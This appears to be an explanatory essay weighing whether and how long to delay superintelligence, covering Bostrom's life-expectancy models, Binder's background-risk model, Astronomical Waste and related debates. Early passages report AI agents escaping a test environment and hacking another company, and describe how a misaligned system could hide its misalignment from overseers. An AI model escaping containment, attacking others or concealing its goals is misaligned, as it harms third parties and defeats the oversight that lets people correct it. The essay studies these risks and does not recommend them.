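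That comparison favours the agents. The humans had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not revise it after seeing a result. The agents' best method was the highest scorer of roughly 150, so some of its lead was probably luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and treat the result as evidence for a division of labour in which agents find promising methods and humans refine them. Even with that division of labour, a few months of delay could allow a lot of this kind of work.

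It is less clear that the work would reduce the risk of takeover. The study covers only failures that a benchmark can detect, which were chosen partly for that reason. It contrasts them with problems such as getting a model to reveal what it knows, where a human has to judge the answer and may judge wrongly. The agents were also far more capable than the models they repaired, most of which had between two and four billion parameters. With superintelligence, the people and systems doing the repairs would be weaker than the system they were repairing.

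An earlier Anthropic experiment came closer to that situation. It used a weak "teacher" model to train a stronger "student", as a stand-in for humans supervising superhuman AI, and measured how much of the student's ability the training brought out. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 found better training methods than a human team had. But The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains disappeared in production.

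Failures outside the laboratory support the same conclusion. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Kokotajlo says the incident combined several kinds of behaviour that researchers had already seen separately, so the warning signs had not led to a fix in time. Asked why companies can't keep correcting such problems as they appear, he said the worst failures may stay hidden until it is too late, because a capable, misaligned system could realise that it is misaligned and conceal it. Safety work may therefore be advancing quickly on visible failures, while its progress on hidden ones remains largely unknown.

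### Would a few years be enough?

Some of the risk may remain however long safety work goes on, for instance because the methods cannot produce a safe superintelligence at all. Using only a rate of safety progress means assuming that more work can eventually remove nearly all of the risk. If the remaining risk, or floor, is F, the initial risk is R and the removable part shrinks by a fraction s each year, the risk after t years of delay is F + (R − F)(1 − s)^t.

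The table applies this formula to an initial risk of 75%. The floors are illustrative, and so is the assumption in two rows that the removable part of the risk halves every year. Lifland's figures imply the 18% rate in the middle row.

| Assumption | 1 year | 3 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every year, floor of 5% | 40% | 14% | 5% |
| Falls 18% a year, no floor | 62% | 41% | 10% |
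| Halves every year, floor of 60% | 68% | 62% | 60% |

Those who think a few years would help a great deal expect something like the top row. Amodei, who hopes for an extra year or two, is one of them. They can point out that researchers finally have capable models to study, that AI can now do much of the research, and that a company in a race has no time to rewind a training run and start again. On this view, going at full speed is so dangerous that even a short slowdown would help a lot. If a round of auditing and retraining took two months, one extra year would allow six more rounds at the stage when mistakes matter most.

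The weakness of this view is that fixing visible failures may end the delay too early. Benchmark scores would improve, the companies would declare their systems safe, and nobody would know whether the hidden failures had been fixed too. Hamamoto reports that the AI Futures Project objects to a slowdown of a few months because safety teams would be too small, too rushed and too optimistic about their own work. With three more years, the teams would be less rushed but might still be too optimistic.

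Kokotajlo's view is closer to the middle row. He considers a few months far too short and is unsure whether even a decade would be enough, but he thinks enough time, used well, would probably solve the problem. His group's plan allows the pause before superintelligence to continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved.

Yudkowsky and Soares hold a more pessimistic view, closer to the bottom row. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes Soares's response to the plan. Soares calls it the best concrete vision of a positive future that he has seen, but he doubts that it would work as written. His reasoning goes roughly as follows:

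1. Methods at all like today's probably cannot produce a safe superintelligence.
2. Humans working on alignment with AI systems are therefore likely to settle on wrong answers.
3. If the research did show that they should stop, they would probably press on anyway.
4. So more years on the present path would remove little of the risk, and governments should shut the development down.

On Soares's argument, ten years would be little better than three unless people used them to find a different approach. He and Kokotajlo both say that a few years are not enough, but Kokotajlo wants more time for a research programme that he thinks can succeed, while Soares wants that programme to stop.

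Soares's argument depends mostly on his first premise, which nobody has shown to be true or false. Experiments on current models can't settle it because they don't show what happens when a system becomes much more capable than its overseers. There is some evidence against his third premise. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results in internal safety tests. But this is weak evidence, because giving up one model is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up superintelligence. Soares himself thinks Plan A might turn up evidence alarming enough to persuade world leaders to shut down development, so he does not regard attempting it as completely fatal.

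The strongest argument against a shutdown is that it might not last. The AI Futures Project thinks even a well-run shutdown would plausibly collapse into another race within about a decade. Researchers would have had only older models to study during the shutdown, so they would enter that race with less safety progress than under Plan A. The group is still sympathetic to a shutdown and says it might be the better plan, depending on how durable an agreement between the United States and China would be and how hard alignment is. If alignment is harder, a shutdown sacrifices less, because the research it stops would have been less likely to succeed.

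### Years before the dangerous systems exist

A delay may also do little good if it comes too early, as Amodei argued about 2023. The AI Futures Project likewise thinks extra time is most useful late in takeoff, when moving too fast is riskier and the available AI can do more of the safety work. It criticises its own proposal to limit the computing power used for AI research because most of the time gained would come at relatively low capability levels. Bostrom's model also allows the rate of safety progress to vary between stages.

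This argument is strong for alignment research but weak for institutions. Regulators can learn to audit AI companies before those companies build very dangerous systems, and security work can start as soon as someone funds it. A government that plans to wait for the automated coder might also change its mind, or recognise the milestone only after companies have passed more dangerous ones. The AI Futures Project gives both as reasons to begin earlier.

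Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* describes what the world might look like if AGI took about 20 more years to arrive. AI would already be part of ordinary economic life, and people working on safety would understand the transition better and have more money. Takeoff would probably also be slower, but that depends on the research being hard. After a deliberate delay, the research might be no harder than before, and an overhang could make takeoff faster.

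The AI Futures Project's staff disagree about whether to slow AI development sharply now. Some think it would clearly be good, while others think it would make little difference or help slightly. They disagree partly because their median forecasts for when the automated coder will arrive range from 2027 to 2030. They all want governments to try a moderate slowdown immediately, so that regulators get practice before they need to enforce a severe one.

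## What waiting costs people alive now

Even if a slowdown makes AI safer, people will go on dying during it of conditions that AI might have cured. Bostrom, a philosopher known for his earlier warnings about AI risk, has tried to estimate how much people alive today would lose from such a delay. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He leaves for later work the impersonal view, which also counts people who might come to exist.

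Most of the benefit in his calculation comes from the cures and the reversal of ageing that he expects from a successful superintelligence. It might regrow the neurons that Alzheimer's disease destroys, or kill every tumour cell without the side effects of chemotherapy. Nobody has shown that AI can do any of this, so his numbers depend on the assumption that it can.

### Now or never

The simplest version is a choice between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. Bostrom assumes that without it people have 40 years left on average, rounding the difference between world life expectancy at birth (about 73) and the median age (a little over 30). If the launch succeeds, everyone's yearly chance of dying falls to about 0.07%, the same as for a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. If that chance stayed constant, people would live another 1,400 years on average.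 If the launch fails, everyone dies immediately.

Let x be the chance of failure. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%. At a 50% risk, people would have an average of 700 years ahead of them instead of 40.

The 97% limit depends heavily on the assumed average of 1,400 years. If AI raised the average from 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 33%. If each of those 60 years were also twice as good as a year today, the limit would be 67%.

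Bostrom does not call a 97% risk acceptable. He told a reader that this model only identifies when life expectancy rises and ignores much that matters. Its most obvious omission is the option of launching later.

### How long to wait

Bostrom's timing model adds that option. It uses these symbols:

- t is the number of years until the launch, and t* is the best choice of t.
- m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40 or 2.5%.
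- m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.07%.
- p₀ is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone.
- g is the yearly rate of safety progress.
- r is the same rate in continuous form, −ln(1 − g). If g is 10%, r is about 0.105.

After t years the risk has fallen to p₀e^(−rt), and the expected number of remaining years is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) × 1/m₁

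The first term is the time that people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living until the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. E(t) is highest at

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch immediately.

Putting t* back into the expression for risk gives the risk at the best launch date, (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), which does not depend on the starting risk p₀. If safety improves by 10% a year, people should launch once the risk falls to about 19%, whether it began at 30% or at 95%. A higher starting risk only makes the wait longer. If the risk is already below 19%, waiting brings no net benefit.

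At a 19% risk, the gains and losses from waiting another year balance. The extra year would cut the risk by about two percentage points, but 2.5% of people would die during it. About four fifths of them would otherwise have survived the launch, so the loss is also about two points. The safety gain is larger than the loss only when the risk is above 19%.

| Safety progress per year | Risk at which waiting stops paying | Best delay from a 20% risk | Best delay from a 50% risk |
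|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 20% | 10% | 3.2 years | 7.3 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The best delay is longest at middling rates of progress. At 1% a year, waiting achieves too little to be worth the deaths, and at 90% a year the work is soon done. With no progress at all, the limit returns to the 97% of the now-or-never choice. (One entry in Bostrom's own table looks like a slip. For a 95% risk and 1% progress he gives a wait of 14.3 years, but his formula gives about 31.)

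In Bostrom's model, delaying is better than racing if the risk is as high as the AI Futures Project thinks, despite his paper's reputation for favouring speed. Eli Lifland's estimates start at a 75% risk of AI takeover and imply that it falls by about 18% a year. With those numbers, the best delay is nearly ten years. If the risk halved every year instead, the best delay would be four and a half years. The comparison is loose, because Lifland estimates the chance of a takeover, which might leave many people alive, whereas Bostrom's p₀ is the chance that everyone dies. If the risk starts at 5% and falls by 10% a year, it is best in the model to launch at once.

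The model gives stranger results for people who think much of the risk can never be removed. Suppose the risk starts at 75% and can never fall below 60%, and the part above 60% halves every year. Under the model, the best plan is then to wait about three and a half years and launch at a 61% risk, because even that is far better than never launching. Nate Soares, whose view is close to these numbers, would shut the work down instead.

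### A three-year delay

Suppose a launch today would carry a 20% risk. People would have 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 years ahead of them on average. With a launch three years later, they would live about 2.9 years each in the meantime (slightly less than three, because some would die), and 92.8% of them would still be alive at the launch. If p is the risk by then, the delay breaks even when

2.9 + 0.928 × (1 − p) × 1,400 = 1,120

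which gives p = 14%. The break-even reduction is therefore six percentage points, and safety would have to improve by about 11% a year to achieve it.

If a successful launch gives people 60 years of life instead of 1,400, the same three-year delay is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk from 20% to below about 19%. Progress of 2% a year would be enough. If AI adds nothing to life expectancy, the delay is worthwhile even if the risk stays at 20%, because people get three safe years before a risky launch that doesn't benefit them. Two people can therefore agree about the danger of AI and still disagree about the delay, because one expects an end to ageing and the other expects somewhat better cancer drugs. The second person would also wait much longer. If the risk starts at 20% and progress is 10% a year, the best delay is about 11 years when success means 60 years of life, compared with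 8 months when it means 1,400.

In the model, 7.2% of people die during the three-year delay. If the starting risk is below about 7%, the delay would therefore do more harm than good, even if it removed the risk entirely.

But that 7.2% is much too high. A death rate of 2.5% a year would mean 200 million deaths a year in a population of eight billion. Bostrom's own figure for daily deaths works out to about 62 million a year, or 0.78%. His 2.5% is the constant rate that would give people 40 more years on average. But most people are still young or middle-aged, and most of them will die in old age, so fewer people will die in the next few years than a constant rate implies. This matters little for a delay of several decades, but it makes short delays look about three times as deadly as they would be.

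With a death rate of 0.78%, only about 2.3% of people would die during a three-year delay, so to be worthwhile the delay would have to reduce the risk from 20% to about 18% instead of 14%. If progress cuts the remaining risk by 10% each year, waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk falls to 6% instead of 19%, so the best delay starting from 20% would be about 11 years instead of 8 months. The true answer is somewhat shorter, though still a matter of years, because people alive today would die at a higher rate as they got older.

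### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

So far, a year of life in the year 3000 has counted as much as one next year. Many people care less about the distant future, and Bostrom allows for this with a discount rate. At 3% a year, a year of life 50 years from now is worth about a fifth of one today. The 1,400 years then count as 33, and the 40 years as 18. This makes success worth less than twice as much as ordinary life, instead of 35 times as much, and lowers the limit in the now-or-never choice from 97% to 44%. Discounting therefore favours a later launch if life afterwards is longer but no better.

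If life after the launch is also better, people have more reason to hurry, but only up to a point, because they also have more reason to make sure they live to enjoy it. At a 3% discount rate and 10% progress a year, it is best to wait while the risk is above 34%, however good life would be afterwards.

A large enough improvement in life also reverses the effect of discounting, because impatient people dislike waiting for something better. With a 50% risk and 10% progress a year, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the best delay from 10.4 years to 12.5 if life gets no better, but shortens it from 7.7 years to 5.7 if life becomes twice as good.

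Bostrom's last adjustment is for risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them, although the expected number of years would be the same. He models this by raising the total value of a person's years to the power 0.74, a typical estimate from health economics. Doubling that total then makes it only 1.67 times as good, so a person would need at least a 60% chance of winning to take the bet. Applying the estimate to lives of many centuries is an extrapolation.

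The table gives the best delay as each adjustment is added to the ones above it. All four rows keep Bostrom's 2.5% death rate.

| Assumptions | 20% risk, 10% progress a year | 50% risk, 10% progress a year | 50% risk, 50% progress a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | none | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
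| Risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

If the risk halves every year, the adjustments hardly matter, and starting from a 50% risk, the best delay is between three and four years in every row. People who expect progress this fast can agree on a delay of a few years without settling how much they value the distant future. If progress is slow, the adjustments matter a great deal.

None of the adjustments brings the risk at launch close to the fixed limits others have proposed. Even with all of them included, assuming a 50% starting risk and 10% progress a year, the launch still takes place at a risk of about 21%, ten times what Scott Aaronson would accept.

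### Who gains from an early date

Bostrom's formula, assuming 10% progress a year, gives very different results by age and health when it uses individual death rates instead of an average. For a patient with a life expectancy of one year, waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk is below 90%. For someone with a life expectancy of ten years, the threshold is 48%. If the risk starts at 50%, the best delay is about four months for the person with ten years left and over nine years for the average person.

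Judged by length of life alone, healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have almost no reason to accept a serious risk from launching AI until they begin to age. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would give everyone the death rate these people already have. At that rate, their chance of dying during a ten-year wait would be only about 0.7%. They might still miss some better years by waiting.

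People whose lives are hard because of poverty have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one, and they also tend to die sooner. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. Bostrom says the gap in remaining years is considerably smaller, since poor countries have younger populations, but does not close.

He then considers prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Since the old, the sick and the poor gain most from an early launch, giving them priority generally favours an earlier date. For age, however, the result depends on what makes a person badly off:

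- If it is having few years left, old people get priority and the best date moves forward.
- If it is having lived few years so far, young people get priority and the best date tends to move back.
- If it is having a short life in total, the best date moves forward in rich countries, where Bostrom expects people now aged about 80 to have the shortest lives overall. Younger people will benefit from decades of medical progress.
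- If a life is complete at about 70 and further years add little, the best date moves back a long way. Old people have little to gain, and young people could lose the years they still need.

Bostrom rejects the second and fourth options. Against the second, he imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 without a treatment that would let them live to 50, when there is only one dose. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim just for having lived less so far. Against the fourth, he argues that extra years seem worthless at 80 mainly because of illness, pain and loneliness, which the treatments are supposed to remove. Even now, many old people value their time highly. In a study he cites of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

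Bostrom's answer to the fourth option is persuasive if the treatments restore youth, but much less so if they only prolong old age. The argument from poverty also depends on who receives the treatments. A failed launch would kill rich and poor people at the same time, but the benefits of a successful one might reach the poor years after the rich. Bostrom's paper sets aside the question of who would share in those benefits, which anyone arguing for haste on behalf of the poor needs to answer.

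### Would the treatments come so soon?

The models assume that death rates fall on the day of the launch. Bostrom himself gives reasons to doubt this when he discusses systems slightly short of AGI. He thinks they are unlikely to reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then take more time to reach the whole world.

Superintelligence would not remove all of these obstacles. It might find a drug in a week, but doctors can't observe the drug's five-year effects until someone has taken it for five years. Factories also have to produce it, clinics have to administer it, and somebody has to pay. A superintelligence might shorten some of these steps, for instance by predicting side effects so well that regulators accept smaller trials. Amodei is very optimistic about AI in science. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, as Häggström describes it, he hopes for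 a century of scientific progress within a decade. Even at that speed, many people would die during the decade.

If treatments come ten years after launch, the average benefit falls from 1,400 years to about 1,100, but the case for haste changes little. A three-year delay would still postpone both launch and treatments by three years, and the risk at which the delay breaks even would still be about 14%.

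The lag between launching advanced AI and getting treatments from it matters for the people with the most urgent claim, those who are already dying. At a constant death rate that gives a patient one more year on average, the chance of surviving five years is less than 1%. If a treatment arrived five years after the launch, nearly all of the patients who are dying today would miss it, but the launch would put all of them at risk immediately.

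A delay in superintelligence need not delay medicine by the same amount. If regulators and manufacturers used a three-year delay to prepare, new treatments might arrive only one year later than they would have without it. That would avoid about two thirds of the deaths that a three-year wait for treatments would cause. A rule that restrained only the most general systems would also leave specialised medical AI in use.

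Waiting would put people alive now at even less risk if medicine began to slow ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom's example is becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years would then carry no more risk of death than waiting less than ten years does now, and it might be best to use the time to make AI very safe. He does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, and readers of the forum LessWrong, where he also published the paper, criticised him for this. Some added that people could have their brains preserved in the hope of later revival. Bostrom agreed that advances in either field would justify a later date, but replied that progress against ageing has been slow and that hardly anyone chooses preservation. Both replies are fair, but assuming that superintelligence is the only escape from ageing gives the highest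 estimate of the harm from waiting.

### Do life-years measure what people want?

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, complained in the comments on Bostrom's paper that its calculations leave out much of what ordinary people care about, including their children having happy lives, the world not ending, and living in a world they understand. He wrote that in the surgery comparison, a planner decides when to operate and the patient's preferences play no part.

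Bostrom agreed that concern for one's children favours a later date, but replied that concern for one's parents favours an earlier one. He said that people already don't understand most technology, so AI might help them understand the world. He also said that analysing what a choice would do for people does not settle who should make it. A patient, for example, can consult an analysis and still be the one who decides about an operation. He accepted that the wish for the world not to end needs a separate analysis, which he had set aside.

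Bostrom's last concession, about the wish for humanity to continue, matters most. Concern for one's parents and concern for one's children may favor opposite choices about delay, as he says, but nothing in his paper offsets this wish. A person alive today can have it without believing that future people count morally, so even a person-affecting view could include it.

Häggström makes a similar but harsher criticism. He thinks the model is far from most people's preferences because it assumes they care only about their own well-being. A defender might answer that people are confused about what they really want and that the model comes closer to it. Häggström calls this paternalism and, though he doesn't reject all paternalism, he rejects a kind that offers people radical life extension at a 95% risk of killing them all.

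The patient with one year to live illustrates his suspicion. If treatments arrived five years after the launch, the patient would have about one chance in 150 of surviving until then. Because the treatment would bring 1,400 years, this small chance is worth more than nine expected years, and the patient could gain life expectancy by accepting a 90% risk of immediate death. Very few patients would accept that risk. Discounting and risk aversion would lower the 90%, but a huge benefit can dominate an average even when hardly anyone lives to receive it.

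In a footnote to the paper, Bostrom says that the risk could also stand for the expected share of people who die at the launch. In the simplest model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is therefore as good as the certain death of 97% of people, followed by very long lives for the rest. The second option would horrify most people. When a LessWrong reader pressed him on this, Bostrom answered that killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from allowing a technology to develop, and that a lottery would leave people with very unequal lives. Those are good reasons to treat the two cases differently, but life expectancy does not capture them, so they count against using it alone to judge either case.

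Death is also the worst result in the models. Some failures could be worse, such as a small group using AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If failure meant 1,400 years as bad as the years after success are good, the limit in the now-or-never choice would fall from 97% to about 49%. Bostrom points out that failure could also be milder than in the models, since a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone.

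### May this view guide policy?

Bostrom says his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions", because nobody controls the date of superintelligence, a badly designed pause could do harm, and he has considered only the interests of existing people. In his reply to Kulveit, he added that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct. He regards it as one part of a more complicated ethics, or as one group in a "moral parliament" that gives weight to several theories.

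Häggström accuses Bostrom of preparing a motte-and-bailey, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim would be that humanity should hurry, and the modest one that Bostrom has only calculated what a certain view implies. Häggström also criticises him for publishing the analysis that favours speed before the one about humanity's future, which Häggström thinks might come too late. The thought of policymakers reading the paper gives him nightmares, and he worries that it will encourage Amodei to press ahead.

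Kulveit expected people to quote the paper in the same misleading way. Bostrom admitted that this was plausible, and said that he has no particular talent for staying "on message". The paper contains clear warnings, but it also states without qualification that surgery is the appropriate comparison. It ends by summing up its findings in the motto "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to AGI and then perhaps pausing before full deployment, and a reader who remembers only the motto will take it as advice.

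Another commenter went further and called the person-affecting view, as the paper uses it, "deeply sociopathic". The commenter asked what would have happened if earlier generations had reasoned this way. They would have staked everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. The figures support part of this criticism. If people can expect 40 more years without a gamble and 1,400 if it succeeds, any gamble with more than a 3% chance of success raises life expectancy, and a generation that accepted such odds would very probably have been the last.

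Bostrom's defence was that governments already care far more about their living citizens than about people who might exist in the distant future. This is the weaker of his two points, because caring less about future people is different from not minding if there are none. He also considers it normal and healthy for philosophers to work out what a view implies without endorsing it. He is right, and without such work nobody would know how much people alive now would lose from a delay.

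People could also misuse the person-affecting view to serve their own interests. Binder (2021) concludes in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take even larger gambles than humanity as a whole. An ageing head of an AI company could use Bostrom's formula with his own death rate and reach a much earlier deployment date than his younger customers would choose. To apply the formula fairly, a government would need the death rates of the whole population, an honest estimate of when treatments would reach the poor, and some way to count the wish of people alive today for others to come after them.

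## What changes when future generations count

On the impersonal view, an existential catastrophe would also prevent every life that might have followed. Delay also causes a loss on this view, because people who could have lived good lives in the meantime never exist. Bostrom (2003) compared the two losses in *Astronomical Waste*, more than twenty years before his paper on people alive now, and firmly favored safety.

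### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom argues that nearly all the energy of the stars goes to waste, and that an advanced civilisation could use it to support people. The Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly 10^13 stars. If each star could support ten billion people, the supercluster would hold 10^23 people at a time. If those people lived about a century, every second of delay in settling it would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. The figure would be higher if the people were simulated. A computer built around a star might perform 10^42 operations a second and a human brain perhaps 10^17, so the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second.

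Even with these losses from delay, avoiding an existential catastrophe matters more than haste, because a catastrophe would lose as many lives in every later second as well. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas any realistic delay would last for years or decades. Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

To check the figure, suppose the usable future ends at a fixed date T years from now and is equally good throughout. A delay of d years loses d/T of it, and raising the chance of survival by one percentage point gains 1% of it. These are equal when d = 0.01T, so if the future lasts one billion years, the break-even delay is 10 million years. A three-year delay would then break even if it lowered the risk by about three parts in a billion.

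It makes no difference to this calculation whether a star supports ten billion people or ten, because that number multiplies both the loss from delay and the loss from catastrophe. The result depends on how long the future lasts. If humanity had only 400 good years ahead, reducing the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point would make up for four years of delay.

Bostrom simplifies the advice for utilitarians to "Minimize existential risk!" Following it does not always mean waiting, because some existential risks build up while humanity waits, and *Astronomical Waste* does not model those risks.

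### The risk of waiting

Damon Binder's 2021 model does. Call b the background existential risk, the yearly chance that something other than AI kills everyone or ruins humanity's prospects for good. A nuclear war from which the survivors eventually recovered would not count. Binder assumes that a successful superintelligence ends this risk. He also assumes that the future after success is so valuable that nothing before it matters. If p(t) is the transition risk after t years, the chance that humanity gets through is

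P(t) = e^(−bt) × (1 − p(t))

The first factor is the chance of surviving the wait, and the second is the chance that the launch succeeds. Waiting helps as long as p falls each year by more than b × (1 − p). We multiply b by (1 − p) because a catastrophe during the wait makes no difference if the launch was going to fail anyway.

Suppose the transition risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, and b is 0.1%. In the first year, waiting removes about two percentage points of transition risk, while b lowers the chance of success by 0.08 points. Waiting keeps improving humanity's chance of success until the transition risk falls to b/(b + r), where r is 0.105, as in Bostrom's model. That limit is 0.9%, which takes about 29 years to reach. The chance of success is then 96%, compared with 80% for an immediate launch. If b is 1%, the limit is 8.7%, the best wait is about eight years, and the chance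 of success rises only to 84%.

| Background existential risk per year | Best wait if safety improves 10% a year | Best wait if it improves 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003% | 62 years | 243 years |
| 0.1% | 29 years | 72 years |
| 1% | 8 years | none |

Bostrom's calculation for people alive now has the same structure. His limit was (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), where m₀ and m₁ are the death rates before and after the launch. If nobody died after a successful launch, m₁ would be zero and the formula would be Binder's, with m₀ in place of b. Here m₀ is the yearly chance that a given person dies while waiting, whereas b is the yearly chance that humanity is lost. With Bostrom's death rate of 2.5%, the best wait from the same starting point is eight months.

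About 0.78% of people die each year. For waiting to be as harmful on the impersonal view, the annual existential risk from sources other than AI would have to be about as high, which means a better than even chance of losing humanity within a century. Few people think this background risk is that high. If it is 0.1% a year, the benefit of a three-year delay equals its harm when the delay lowers the risk from the transition to advanced AI from 20% to 19.8%.

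If the background risk is constant, humanity should eventually launch AI, however dangerous it remains, because something else would otherwise destroy humanity. Binder's warning about selfish actors follows from the same formula. If a government sees a 1% yearly chance that nuclear war will destroy it, while the risk to humanity is 0.1%, it will want to launch after eight years instead of 29.

### Other dangerous technologies

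The best wait depends heavily on b, which Stephen McAleese tries to estimate in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), using figures from the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. Ord puts the existential risk per century at 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and at 1 in 10,000 for natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. The total is about 0.003% a year.

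McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have carried a 50% risk, and that each year of alignment research removes about one percentage point. He calls both numbers very uncertain. If they are roughly right, a year of waiting removes 300 times as much risk as it adds, and he thinks humanity could wait a thousand years without building up much risk of this kind.

Technologies that do not exist yet are a much bigger danger. Ord puts the existential risk this century at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 from unforeseen dangers, and 1 in 50 from other human causes. Together they total about 8%, nearly as much as the 10% he gives for AI. An aligned superintelligence could help humanity through these other dangers if it comes first. If it comes last, humanity has to survive all of them and then face the risk from AI as well.

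This is a good reason not to wait a century, but a weak one against a three-year delay. Spread evenly, 8% a century is about 0.09% a year, so three years would add roughly a quarter of a percentage point. Even at McAleese's slow rate of progress, those three years would remove three points.

However, the risk may not be spread evenly over time. If cheap equipment soon allowed anyone to make a pandemic virus, much of the century's risk could fall within a few years, and a delay might prolong that dangerous period. AI that falls just short of superintelligence might also help people design such a virus, so a delay that left those systems on sale could itself raise b. McAleese would prefer to slow all dangerous technologies together while speeding up protective ones, but he admits that the necessary coordination may be hard to achieve.

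### How much risk to accept for one year

In the LessWrong post *Winning the power to lose*, KatjaGrace (2025) argued that people who want to speed AI up and people who want to slow it down mostly want the same outcome and disagree about the facts. Several commenters replied that the two groups also disagree about values, and gave numbers for how much existential risk they would accept to get AI a year sooner.

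| Commenter | Risk accepted per year of delay avoided | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Logan Riggs | 1% | About 1% of people die each year, and only people alive now count |
| Matthew Barnett | Nearer 1% than 0.1% | His reading of common sense, from what people spend on health |
| Ryan Greenblatt | 0.1% | His own view, including the risk of war and other shocks during the delay |
| habryka | 0.01% | His guess at what society would endorse |
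| Ryan Greenblatt | 0.002% | His own view if deaths are the only cost of delay |

The dispute between 0.1% and 0.01% was largely a misunderstanding. Habryka said he would be extremely surprised if any government knowingly took a 0.1% risk of extinction to get AGI a year earlier. Greenblatt explained that he was imagining a world where the United States was already acting strongly against misaligned AI. In that world, each year of delay brings a roughly 1% chance of a shock, such as a nuclear war or a terrible pandemic, after which someone might develop AI under worse government. Habryka agreed that the figure made sense on that basis. If deaths are the only harm considered, Greenblatt accepts a fifth of the risk that habryka thinks society would.

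Greenblatt's 0.1% is therefore mostly a background risk like Binder's b. If a shock has a 1% chance of happening each year and would raise the transition risk by ten percentage points, each year of exposure adds 0.1 points to that risk on average. The shock need not destroy humanity by itself, so this kind of risk could be much larger than the 0.003% McAleese takes from Ord.

Greenblatt would accept a 0.002% risk of existential catastrophe to get advanced AI a year sooner. Since about 0.7% of people die each year, this implies that he considers such a catastrophe about 350 times as bad as the death of everyone alive. *Astronomical Waste* gives the future far more weight. By its reasoning, if the future lasts a billion years, a one-year speedup would justify a risk of only one in a billion, 20,000 times lower than Greenblatt's figure.

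Barnett supports his much higher figure by noting that societies spend enormous sums on medicine and very little on preventing existential catastrophes. Greenblatt replies that people also spend little on defeating ageing, and care more about children living full lives than about old people living longer. Spending is also weak evidence of how much people care, because a patient who pays for an operation gets the benefit, while someone who pays to reduce the risk of extinction shares the benefit with eight billion others. People would therefore underspend on reducing that risk even if they cared a great deal about it.

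Based on the figures in the table, a three-year delay would have to reduce the risk by between 0.006 and 3 percentage points to be justified. Eli Lifland's estimates imply a fall of about 13 points in the first year alone, which would satisfy everyone in the exchange. Barnett, by contrast, puts the chance that AI directly causes human extinction within 30 years at about 4%, and doubts that a one-year pause would meaningfully reduce it. He suspected that this was his main disagreement with Greenblatt, which is close to what KatjaGrace had argued.

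### Would the future be long?

Bostrom's figure of a billion years depends on the assumption that humanity becomes safe after the transition. The philosopher David Thorstad challenges that assumption in *High risk, low reward*. His simplest model gives every century the same value v and the same extinction risk r, so the expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r. That equals the value of 999 centuries if the risk is 0.1% a century, but only four centuries if it is 20%.

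Suppose somebody reduces this century's risk by some fraction and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. The benefit is that fraction of the value of one century, however high the risk is. Removing this century's risk entirely is therefore worth only one century of human life, because in a dangerous world something else would soon destroy humanity. The benefit is larger if later centuries are better than this one, but it grows far less if the risk is high. For example, if the value of a century rises with the square of time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 present centuries when the risk is 20% a century, and nearly 50,000 when it is 0.2%.

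People who believe that risk is high now and that reducing it has astronomical value must therefore assume that the danger will pass soon, which is called the "time of perils" hypothesis. If a risk of 20% per century lasts for two centuries and then falls to 0.1%, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 16 centuries. (Thorstad writes 160, but his table and formula give 16.) If the dangerous period lasts for twenty centuries, the same cut is worth less than half a century.

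Thorstad finds little reason to expect the danger to pass. He considers whether humanity will grow wiser, whether richer societies will buy more safety, and whether people will settle other planets. He thinks settlement would help against asteroids, but doubts that a few colonists on Mars could hold out against a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth.

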